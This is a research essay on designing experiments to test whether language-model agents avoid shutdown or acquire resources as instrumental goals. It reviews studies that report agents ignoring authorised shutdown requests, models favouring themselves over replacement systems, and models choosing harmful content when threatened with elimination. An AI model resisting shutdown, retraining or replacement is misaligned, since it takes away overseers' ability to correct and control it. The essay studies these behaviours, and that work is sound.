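In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in ordinary software work. They inserted shutdown requests at ten points in tasks and recorded sessions, using six scenarios and seven models. Some agents verified that a request was authorised and still didn't comply, explicitly giving priority to their unfinished work. This is useful to know about these products even without a theory about final goals.

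A test with prompted goals shows whether a given system will take drastic steps to complete a given task, while trained goals let researchers test whether agents that want different things end up wanting the same means. The second question matters most for goals that training might produce by accident.

Experimenters can test prompted and trained bridge builders in the same workshop. If the two behave alike there, later work could use the prompted version, which is much cheaper. Experimenters can't assume in advance that they will behave alike, partly because a prompted goal may not last as long as the experiment.

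### How prompted goals weaken

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a stock-trading simulation. The system prompt told a language model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. A drift score of 0 means the agent invested at least as faithfully as it did without pressure, and a score of 1 means the strongest drift possible.

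When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

In another condition, which bears more directly on instrumental convergence, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards reducing emissions, then return to the emissions goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. The evidence suggested that this was partly pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever its context shows it doing. In the workshop, an archivist that had gathered timber for thirty steps might keep gathering for the same reason, and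 an observer could easily mistake this for a growing drive to acquire resources.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models. The models from 2025 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini did drift. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. In a harder version, the inherited run included a temporary phase of 32 steps, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

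Each episode in a persistent chain begins, by design, with the holdings and notes that earlier episodes left. A mistaken purchase in episode 2 is still there in episode 9 and suggests a goal that isn't in the prompt. The experimenter can repeat the prompt at the start of each episode, but this gives the agent a new instruction to obey each time.

The direction in which an agent drifts depends on its training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes coding agents that increasingly broke rules in their system prompts when pressured with appeals to a safety-related value such as privacy or security. The effect differed between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. A prompted goal thus competes with values the model already has, and may have less influence on the agent over a long run.

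Drift is also hard to recognise while it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to the way drift builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that evaluators have no accepted criterion for separating drift from sensible adaptation. In a small workshop, the experimenter has a better standard than most evaluators because they can calculate the best plan for each goal. If the best archivist would stop gathering timber after one episode, an archivist that continues for three has drifted, provided it can plan well enough to know that one was enough.

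### Which goals fit the training?

Training gives an agent a goal only indirectly, by reinforcing behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action was the best available in each state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

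They then ask what such an agent will do in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead elsewhere. Training never visited the shutdown state or any state the agent can reach from here. The argument goes as follows:

1. Because training never visited these states, it says nothing about their rewards. Swapping the rewards of two of them turns one compatible goal into another.
2. The agent collects the reward of the shutdown state once. Some of the other states are recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. If it cares enough about the future, a recurrent state is worth more than one visit.
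3. Suppose that some compatible goal makes shutdown the best choice. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any of these recurrent states, or the agent would do better to go to one of them.
4. Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state. The higher reward is now in a place the agent can revisit, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.
5. With *n* recurrent states there are *n* such swaps, each giving a different goal. For every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least *n* others favour avoiding it, so the share that avoids shutdown is at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

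For example, with a discount rate of 0.5, an agent that stays in a room forever earns the room's reward multiplied by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to twice the reward. If shutdown has a reward of 5 and the room has a reward of 2, shutdown is worth 5 and staying is worth 4, so the agent prefers shutdown. Swapping the two rewards makes staying worth 10 and shutdown worth 2, so the agent prefers to stay. With nine such rooms, at least 90% of these goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

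In this setting, shutdown gives a reward only once, so a patient agent has an additional reason to avoid it. In the earlier fork, the agent stayed in the shutdown state and kept collecting its reward.

Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high enough discount rate, and no way for the agent to return from the new state to any state it encountered in training. They invite others to relax these simplifying assumptions.

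The assumption about negative rewards matters because many training environments give a small penalty for each step. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes that gave 1 point for reaching an object and took away 0.1 for every other move. An agent more than eleven moves from the object would lose more points on the way than it gained by arriving. If it could shut down without a penalty, doing so would best serve the goal it was trained on. Experimenters studying shutdown should leave such penalties out.

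A persistent workshop usually breaks the last assumption too, because an agent that declines shutdown there goes back to familiar tools and half-built bridges. The theorem then no longer applies, but the experimenter doesn't need it if tests have already established what the agent wants, since that goal determines the value of more time in the workshop.

### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

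The swapping argument shows mathematically, by counting goals, that most compatible goals lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Concluding that the trained agent will probably avoid shutdown also requires assuming that training picks at random from the compatible goals. If training strongly favours a few of them, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown could be anything from 0 to 1, however many rooms there are.

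Thorstad, who also objects to shuffling an agent's values, rejects the random draw. He imagines a person who finds an unattended pet albino snake and can steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. The person has never faced this exact situation, but experience with theft and other animals still makes walking away likely, and adding more bad options hardly changes that. If every compatible goal were equally likely, experience wouldn't carry over to any new situation, and each extra option would make walking away less likely. He argues that current models do carry over what they learn, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. He accepts that the carryover is imperfect and that current training may include too few shutdown requests.

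Brown and Young used mazes to test directly which goals agents learn when several fit their training. Each agent trained on an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, so "go to red things" and "go to crosses" both fit its training perfectly. They then placed each of 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

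Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted the agents most and black attracted them least. The preferences were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, much like a chess rating. In about 90% of the pairs they had left out when fitting the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often.

This counts against the random draw, since the agents' training was compatible with pursuing either colour or shape, yet they did not learn the two equally often. It only partly supports Thorstad's more hopeful picture. The agents generalised in an orderly way, but they followed the features their networks detected most easily, which may not be the ones a designer wants. Image-processing networks are known to favour shape, and language models will have other biases. Krakovna and Kramár's set is therefore best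 used as a list of goals that an experimenter has to rule out, and the probability of each still has to be measured.

### Training a family of agents

For the workshop, every agent should start from a copy of the same network and train for the same time in the same environment. Only the reward differs, with each agent rewarded for bridges standing at the end, boats afloat or records preserved. The prompt describes the tools but doesn't include a goal. Each goal needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two agents with the same reward can still learn different things.

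Brown and Young's results suggest that retraining a finished bridge builder to build boats would be a mistake, even though it would save computing time, because the agent might still want bridges. They trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When both objects shared a feature, the agent came to value it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the objects could change the final preferences considerably.

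The designer also has to vary whatever accompanies each goal. If bridges always stand in the north of the workshop, "go north" fits the training as well as "build bridges" does. Moving the sites around rules out "go north". The agent could also learn to build whatever the materials suggest, and including boat-building materials in the bridge builder's training, without rewarding their use, helps to prevent this.

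### Did the goal take hold?

An agent that builds bridges whenever it sees bridge-building tools may have no goal beyond using those tools. To check, the experimenter can give each agent access to all three projects at once, with a prompt that says only that work may begin. If training has given the agents goals, the bridge builder should choose bridges, the boat builder boats and the archivist records. If all three ask for instructions, they have learned skills but still need a goal from the prompt.

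Researchers who build model organisms, models deliberately trained to show a certain behaviour, use a similar comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to make biased medical decisions, such as recommending aggressive treatment for young patients. They wrote sets of cases with and without the feature that should trigger the bias, and measured how often the model chose the biased answer in each. A high rate in both sets means that the model has learned to give that answer with or without the trigger. The equivalent in the workshop is to count how often the boat builders and archivists build bridges under the same conditions.

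Next, the experimenter should change the surroundings, for example by renaming the tools, redrawing the map or replacing timber with stone. An agent that has learned the goal of building bridges should look for a new way to build them, while one that memorised a routine will probably fail.

The most informative way to check which goal an agent has learned is to test it where the intended goal and a rival goal, called the proxy, require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with "distinguishing" levels, in mazes such as Cheese in the Corner, and scores each agent on both goals. Some agents did poorly on the intended goal but well on the proxy, which showed that they could still navigate but were pursuing the wrong goal. The score on the intended goal alone would have made them look incapable of navigating.

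No finite set of tests can exclude every rival goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this problem as goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour outside it. A test of convergence can tolerate some of this ambiguity. Whether an agent wants bridges or only sturdy bridges matters little, because timber helps with both. The checks should concentrate on rival goals that reach less far into the future, because it matters much more whether the agent wants bridges that are still standing ten episodes later or only a good score today.

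Training can also damage the agent. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. On average, the models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning to 46.7%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers did much less harm than training on example answers alone. A damaged bridge-building agent might ignore a useful stock of timber because it no longer reasons well, so each agent should pass the same planning tests before and after training.

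Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by averaging the trained model's weights with the original's:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

The result is the original model at *q* = 0 and the fully trained one at *q* = 1. An experimenter could also vary *q* between these values. If timber gathering is instrumental, it should increase as the trained goal gets stronger, as long as the agent plans equally well at each value of *q*.

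### What have language models learned to hold on to?

Recent work has trained lasting traits, dispositions and skills into language models. These closely resemble a long-term goal, but none gives a model a specified outcome to bring about over many episodes.

The broadest results come from training traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded such traits. Compared with a model trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computing, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the training set and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. A version trained only on health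 conversations still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. The model trained on all domains was also harder to steer towards bad behaviour with prompts or further training.

A modest amount of reinforcement learning can therefore instil traits that generalize far beyond the training data and persist when a prompt pushes against them. But a grader can judge honesty from a single reply, while a goal about standing bridges has to guide many actions whose results come later. The traits in the study were also chosen partly to discourage power-seeking, and other developers train for similar qualities. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because if a bridge-building agent made from such a model leaves the timber alone, its earlier training may be the reason.

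In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents toward having no preference between long and short runs. The reward falls when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, so the agent learns to choose between long and short runs at random while doing its task well in either. They then gave language models an unfamiliar choice in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. They report that the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The disposition carried over to the new setting, but the models still paid fairly often.

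*Connect the Dots* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on sequences of four tasks. The model earned more reward on the later tasks. The researchers also tested it on sequences of eight tasks and in kinds of environment not used in training. The model was learning to use earlier experience, a skill that would help with any goal. An agent in a persistent workshop needs this skill, and an experimenter could train the skill first and add the different goals afterwards.

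The models described earlier that learned to value their own continued operation are unsuitable for testing instrumental convergence. Their training instills that instrumental goal directly, so they don't have to work it out from another goal.

### Starting from scratch or from a pretrained model

A network trained from random weights has not been exposed to stories about AIs that refuse to be switched off, so if it avoids shutdown, it isn't imitating them. But such networks usually learn only what they can pick up from their environment. Brown and Young trained each of their agents for at least 3 million steps to walk to objects in an 8 × 8 maze. An agent like this may pass by an unfamiliar store of timber because it hasn't learned what timber is for, and that wouldn't be evidence for or against instrumental convergence.

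A pretrained language model can often infer immediately what timber is for, but it also brings associations from its pretraining. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a model in an environment where it needed a key to open a door, and the model reached its goal in about 99% of runs. After the experimenters removed the door, the useless key still influenced the model's behaviour. They suspect the model associates keys with progress in games. Agents trained from scratch, such as the key collectors that Ngo and colleagues describe, also pick up habits, but the experimenter chose everything they learned from and can search it for a habit's cause.

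In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much stories about AI matter by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of written scenarios, where the misaligned action offered a benefit such as survival, resources or freedom from oversight.

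| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions related to the added texts | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly changes the answers. However, a model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% don't show a strong preference for power. The effect of the bad stories was also small and didn't extend to the other questions. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the one trained on extra bad stories chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The good stories had a much larger effect, and it lasted. A pretrained agent may therefore seek or avoid power because of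 the text it was trained on.

One possible compromise is a language model like Tice and colleagues' filtered one, trained on a wide range of text that includes little about how AI is supposed to behave. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and a model of this size is much worse at planning than the leading ones. Their test scenarios also involved only a single choice, made in words, so the results don't show how a filtered model would act over a long chain of choices.

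An easier way to avoid part of the problem is to test for ordinary means, such as gathering timber before winter. Many stories about AI feature machines that resist shutdown or copy themselves, but probably very few feature machines that stock up on timber, so timber is a better first test for a pretrained agent than an off switch. Agents trained from scratch are still useful in a simplified version of the same workshop, where they can be used to check whether the rewards favour gathering timber. If they never learn to gather it even after long practice, the experimenter should look for a fault in the environment before drawing conclusions from the pretrained agents' behaviour.

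## When do consequences matter to the agent?

An outcome is a stake for an agent if it changes how well the agent's goal is later served and the agent's choices respond to that change. For example, a bridge-building agent with a trained goal has something to lose if the experimenter closes its workshop. An experiment can use that loss without settling whether the agent has feelings about it. Whether such agents deserve moral concern is a question to discuss with the experiment's risks.

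The experimenter can calculate how much an event would affect the agent's goal. Suppose the bridge builder completes two bridges per episode in a chain of ten episodes. Closing the workshop after episode 4 would prevent 12 bridges, and closing it after episode 9 would prevent two. The experimenter must measure whether the agent responds to that loss, for example by finding how many bridges it will give up to keep the workshop open. An agent that responds to the size of the loss might sacrifice up to 12 bridges after episode 4 but no more than two after episode 9. If it sacrifices the same number at both points, it is responding to something else, perhaps just to the word "closed".

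### Three ways to create a stake

The easiest way to make consequences matter to a model is to tell it that it will be replaced if it does badly. This works on any model that is already trained, but only if the model believes the threat and has a goal that replacement would harm. A model that doesn't meet these conditions may still react, because it may be imitating threatened characters in stories, who often act desperately.

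The experimenter can instead exclude an agent that fails from the remaining episodes, so that it loses any later reward. That loss is real within the environment whether or not anyone mentions it. But if the experimenter also trains agents on their total reward over the chain of episodes, they learn to avoid the failures that cut the chain short. The test then needs a threat to the agent's operation that never came up in training.

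If the experimenter discards the memory or weights of agents that fail, those agents learn nothing from their removal, because there is nothing left to train. Discarding changes the population instead, much as the outer loops of Krueger and colleagues did. Suppose half the agents are cautious and half are reckless, and in each episode the experimenter discards 10% of the cautious ones and 20% of the reckless ones. After ten episodes, cautious agents make up about 76% of the survivors, although no agent has changed or planned anything. Discarding matters only to agents that know the rule and can act on it before they fail.

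### What does a shutdown end?

A person's body, memories and aims usually end together, but an experimenter can remove a language-model agent's weights, the copies running on those weights, or its memory files, and leave the others. The table shows how each removal would affect an agent that wants as many bridges as possible to be standing at the end of the chain, assuming that the agent needs one episode to relearn its workshop without notes and that nobody else builds bridges.

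| What happens after episode 4 | Bridges lost by the end |
|---|---|
| The running copy stops, and a new copy takes over with the same notes | 0 |
| Someone deletes the notes, and the same model carries on | 2 |
| All copies stop for three episodes, then resume | 6 |
| Further training turns the bridge builder into a boat builder | 12 |
| Someone deletes the weights and every copy | 12 |

This agent has no reason to resist the first event. It has as much reason to resist retraining as deletion, even though a retrained system keeps running. This fits Bostrom's view that software able to copy itself should protect its goals more than any one copy.

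If the agent wants bridges that it builds itself, whether a consequence matters to it depends on what counts as "itself". Replacing the running copy means 12 fewer such bridges if only that copy counts, but no loss if everything running on the same weights counts. Training may not determine which of these the agent learns, because the copy, the weights and the notes usually stay together throughout. The experimenter can test this by letting the agent give something up to protect one of the three at a time. With a commercial model, the experimenter can usually stop a copy or delete its notes but can't delete the developer's weights, so a threat to delete them would be fictional.

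How a model responds to a successor can depend on how closely related the two seem. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,000 scenarios that compare the benchmark scores of a deployed system with those of a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score is up to 5 percentage points higher. A model judges the same scores twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the deployed system when playing that system but recommends replacing it when playing the candidate. Flipping a coin each time would give a rate of 25%.

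Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. When models played the deployed system, they often cited drawbacks that the scenario didn't mention, such as the work of integrating a new system. Migliarini and colleagues also had several models judge the scores as outsiders. Their verdicts were closer to those given in the candidate role than in the deployed role, so the inconsistency came mainly from the deployed role.

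Calling the successor a fine-tuned version of the deployed system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% for one Qwen model. For a version of that model trained to reason at length, the rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, although that version's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs. In another comparison using real model names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Both comparisons suggest that models treat a related successor partly as a continuation of themselves.

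None of this shows that the model has a stake in the functional sense. Each scenario ends with a recommendation, no system is actually replaced, and the model has no later work that replacement would interrupt. A model that cared about the company's results would usually welcome a better system. The bias may come from playing an assigned role, as a lawyer argues for whichever client she has. A low rate can also mislead, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended against its own role both times in 23.7% of scenarios.

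### Would random goals favour survival?

Shutdown harms the bridge builder's goal, but the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has questioned whether goals in general favour survival. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires we know almost nothing about, and asks which of her *N* available acts she is more likely to choose than chance, or 1/*N*, would suggest. In *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, he concludes that random desires give no better than even odds that she will promote her own survival, improve her own thinking, develop technology or acquire resources.

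The conclusion depends on how Sia's desires are sampled. The value she assigns to each complete course of history is sampled independently of the others. If surviving leads to one history and shutdown to another, she is equally likely to prefer either.

Random desires do produce some biases. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. The last bias explains why entering the room was best for 3/4 of reward functions in the earlier fork, where the room had three end states and shutdown had one. If the room had a single end state, entering it would be best for only half of them.

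A small example shows the bias against chance. Sia has three options, two with a guaranteed outcome and one that flips a coin between two other outcomes. If every outcome's value is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the coin flip is best 29% of the time instead of 33%, because averaging two values makes a very high result less likely. Options that keep the future open also tend to make it less predictable, so the bias against chance can conflict with the bias toward keeping options open. When a reader asked about such a case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger.

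Critics have objected to both the structure of the choices and the randomness of the desires in Gallow's models. In an exchange collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Jeremy Gillen argued that the models contained nothing like the actions on Bostrom's list, and that single choices were the wrong place to look for them. Gallow answered that he wanted to prove things about every decision, and that a series of choices can be treated as one choice between whole plans. Gillen then compared a plan of a million small edits with a plan that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger ones. He accepted that random desires favour each plan equally often, but rejected the conclusion Gallow drew from this. Gillen's distinction seems right, because instrumental convergence is about how many goals have a best plan that begins by improving technology, and comparing two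 complete plans doesn't settle that.

The independence assumption is also hard to defend for the goals in an experiment. For example, an agent that wants bridges values two histories with the same number of bridges equally, however much they differ otherwise. Gallow says that critics should focus their objections on his probability distribution over desires, and asks which distribution they would use instead. Experimenters can answer that for their own agents because they chose the agents' goals.

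Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes an argument that doesn't rely on a distribution over goals. If an agent must keep operating for some period to achieve its goal, shutting it down before that period ends makes it less likely to succeed, whatever other agents might want. Clark accepts that this shows an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong the incentive is, so the argument doesn't predict what an agent will do. The argument also assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled. An agent unsure what its goal should be may prefer to let people control the off switch, because their decision to use it is evidence about the right goal.

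Clark's reply works for the bridge builder, but it depends on considering only goals that need continued operation. Thorstad, who presents his objections as an extension of Gallow's, concludes that arguments for power-seeking need explicit assumptions about what agents want and how developers build them. A fair set of goals should therefore include some that shutdown doesn't harm. For example, an archivist in a building that nobody else enters might want only that the records from episode 1 stay unchanged. If this archivist gives up as much to avoid shutdown as the bridge builder does, its goal can't explain why it avoids shutdown.

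### A survival rule in a meme market

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of a stake that exists mainly in words. A language model reads a news article and an online discussion about a real event, then chooses a meme and a community to post it in. It earns points, called karma, for popular posts. Some memes are harmful by the experiment's criteria, such as those that mock a disability or present an invented claim about a public figure as fact. The prompt includes a warning that edgy or offensive memes have a 30% chance of being removed and penalized.

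Under normal conditions, the model had to raise its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. Under pressure, the target was 50,000, and the prompt described a losing streak caused by conservative play and set a karma level below which the model would be eliminated. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%, and Mistral Small from 31% to 38%. Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of the harmful choices by hand and judged 228 to be merely edgy, so "harmful" is a broad label here.

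A follow-up with three models and 33 events varied each part of the pressure separately. Adding the elimination rule in calm language raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. Threatening language alone, a higher target alone, and an instruction to pursue karma aggressively did not raise the rate. So the models were reacting to the rule itself, not just to an alarming tone.

Sakib and colleagues found no drift over time. From the first round, models under pressure stated that karma was their priority, and none of the 20 trends the researchers fitted was statistically significant. But runs of about 25 rounds can be too short to detect large changes. Gemini 3 Flash's fitted trend under normal conditions was a rise of about two points per round, and even that wasn't significant.

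The models' immediate reaction could reflect planning or just a response to a description, since a good planner would also act on a credible rule at once. The payoffs are more informative. A harmful meme posted in the right community earned about half as much karma on average as the best harmless one and was the worse choice in all 98 events, so choosing harmful memes made survival less likely. In an example prompt, the model needed 1,365 karma per round, while the best harmless meme averaged 5,425 if posted in the right place.

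The models couldn't see those averages, so they may have believed that shocking content earns more karma. If so, experience should have corrected them, but there is little sign that it did. When the experimenters raised the removal risk to 50% and disclosed it, harmful choices earned 504 karma on average, compared with 3,076 for other choices. Under full pressure, the models still made harmful choices 42.6% of the time, compared with 40.4% before the change. In a tournament between the ten models, agents chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds after a removal and 34.5% of other rounds. That gap may only reflect differences between the agents, since those that chose harmful memes most often also tended to have the most posts removed.

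The experimenters also replayed the 33 events with the model advising a client instead of investing for itself. If the model's own survival had been driving its choices, harmful recommendations should have fallen, but they rose by 9.1 points on average. For two of the three models, the rise was a single event. The prompt still described somebody facing elimination, and that was enough to produce the behaviour, possibly because the models were trying to rescue the client.

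These results suggest that the models responded to how the prompt described the stakes, and hardly at all to consequences they had experienced. Even the losing streak was only described in the prompt. The effect matters to anyone who deploys agents with such prompts, but it is weak evidence that the models wanted to survive in order to achieve another goal.

### Agents that pay for their own thinking

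In *MemeEconomy*, the threat of elimination did its work through the prompt. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made the loss part of the environment. Five small language models lived in a shared economy for up to 30 rounds, and everything they wrote used energy:

$$C=0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$$

The energy used by each call depended on the number of tokens and the size of the model. A thousand tokens used 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 units for one with 9 billion. In each round, an agent could attempt a multiple-choice question worth 200, 500 or 800 units, give energy to another agent, or do nothing for 10 units. An agent that ran out of energy stopped operating until it received a donation.

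Hansen and colleagues ran each condition five times. When agents had to maximize their own energy, none of them donated. The three smallest always lasted all 30 rounds in this condition, while the two larger ones lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average.

When agents had to maximize the group's total energy, the smaller ones began to revive the larger ones, which received 59 donations over the five runs. Gemma4-E4B, one of the smallest, used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. Yet the five agents' combined active rounds rose only from about 109 to 112 per run. The revived models also earned less than half a unit of energy for each unit they spent, so keeping them running tended to reduce the group's total.

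The donors' behaviour is evidence against a drive to survive above all else. Agents pursuing a group's goal could have reason to put the group first, but the donors' poor results suggest that they either misjudged the benefit or treated reviving others as good in itself. The experiment can't show whether survival was an instrumental goal, because the prompt made staying active the agents' primary motivation. An experimenter could test that by keeping the energy rule, removing the instruction to survive and giving agents different trained goals.

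There is some evidence that these agents learned from consequences. They normally saw a record of their last ten rounds and of other agents' recent results. When this history was removed, the share of attempts that went to the hardest questions rose from 38.1% to 56.6% for agents working for themselves, and from 36.1% to 58.3% for those working for the group. The records apparently made them more careful about questions they were likely to get wrong. The models were small and the results varied a lot between runs, but an agent's memory of past losses does seem able to affect its later choices.

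### Separating the rule from its description

An experimenter can vary a stake and its description independently to find out which one agents respond to. The table assumes that agents plan well, keep notes, and have a goal that more episodes would help them achieve.

| | Failure costs the agent later episodes | Failure has no such effect |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt announces the rule | Agents avoid failure from the start | Agents avoid failure at first, then stop once they see that nothing happens |
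| The prompt doesn't mention the rule | Agents begin to avoid failure once they have seen its effect | Agents have no reason to avoid failure for the sake of later episodes |

An agent is following the description of an announced rule if it keeps avoiding failure long after seeing that the rule is false. If an agent never adjusts to a real but unannounced rule, the experimenter should first check whether it noticed the rule.

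An agent that permanently loses access has no later episode in which to use what it learned. The experimenter therefore needs to make suspensions temporary or let the agent observe what happens to other agents. If the bridge builder is suspended for two episodes, it builds four fewer bridges, but it returns with its notes and enough episodes left in the chain to act differently.

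## How long must the horizon be, and how can training reach it?

The threat of a two-episode suspension affects the bridge builder only if bridges that far ahead count in its present choices. Whether they do depends on three lengths that are easy to mix up:

- the length of the environment, meaning the number of episodes in the chain;
- the horizon of the training signal, meaning how much later a reward can arrive and still reinforce the action that led to it;
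- the agent's planning distance, meaning how far ahead it can work out consequences and act on them.

The shortest of three horizons limits the test: the length of the chain, how far ahead training credits rewards to an action, and how far ahead the agent can plan. If a chain has 50 episodes but training credits each action only with rewards from the next two, the agent has no reason in episode 1 to store timber for episode 30. If training credits the whole chain but the agent can plan only four episodes ahead, it will pass up any action whose reward takes longer to arrive. If the chain has only three episodes, an agent that can plan 50 ahead has no use for the extra range.

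The training signal is the least strict of these limits. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that short-sighted training can still produce behaviour that works over longer periods, since language models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs. A pretrained model may also bring longer-term goals with it, but an experimenter can't count on either effect.

### What a discount rate amounts to

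Discounting has no sharp cut-off, but a discount rate γ can be converted into a number of steps. If the next reward has a weight of 1, the one after it γ, the one after that γ² and so on, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, so all future rewards together weigh as much as ten undiscounted ones. It is 1 at γ = 0, 2 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

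The rule is approximate. At γ = 0.9, the first ten rewards carry about 65% of the total weight, and later rewards carry the rest. A very large reward can therefore influence the agent from well beyond the effective horizon.

Experimenters can also easily apply the rule to the wrong unit. If each episode has 50 steps and γ = 0.99 per step, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or only two episodes. A reward at the same point in the next episode then counts 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, times as much as one now.

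### An investment that pays slowly

Suppose the bridge builder can construct a machine that reduces its reward by 1 unit now and adds 0.2 units in every later episode. Without discounting, the machine needs five later episodes to make up for the lost unit. Building it in the first episode leaves the agent's total reward unchanged if the chain has six episodes, and increases it only if the chain has seven or more.

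In an endless chain with a discount of γ between episodes, the later returns are worth

$$0.2\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots)=\frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This exceeds the cost of 1 only if γ is above 5/6 (about 0.833). At γ = 5/6, the effective horizon is six episodes, the same as the break-even length of the undiscounted chain.

A real experiment has a finite chain and may use discounting as well, so the two limits combine.

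| Episodes in the chain | Discount between episodes above which the machine pays |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | None: it never pays |
| 7 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.879 |
| 20 | 0.838 |
| Endless | 0.833 |

With 50-step episodes, a discount of 0.99 per step falls far short of every value in the table. The experimenter would need at least 0.9964 per step even in an endless chain.

Seven episodes is also too short because the agent has to learn from noisy results. If the reward in each episode varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total over seven episodes has a standard deviation of about 1.3, while the machine adds only 0.2. Over 20 episodes, the machine adds 2.8 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. A chain roughly three times the break-even length makes the benefit much easier to learn, although long chains take more compute.

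The experimenter can measure the agent's planning distance separately from the main test. In a chain of 30 episodes, they explicitly tell the agent to maximize its total reward, then offer it three machines. Each takes 1 unit of reward to build, and they return 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 units per later episode. They break even after two, five and ten episodes, so all three are worth building at the start. If the agent builds the first two and refuses the third, its planning distance is probably between five and ten episodes, and the main test shouldn't depend on a resource that takes fifteen episodes to break even.

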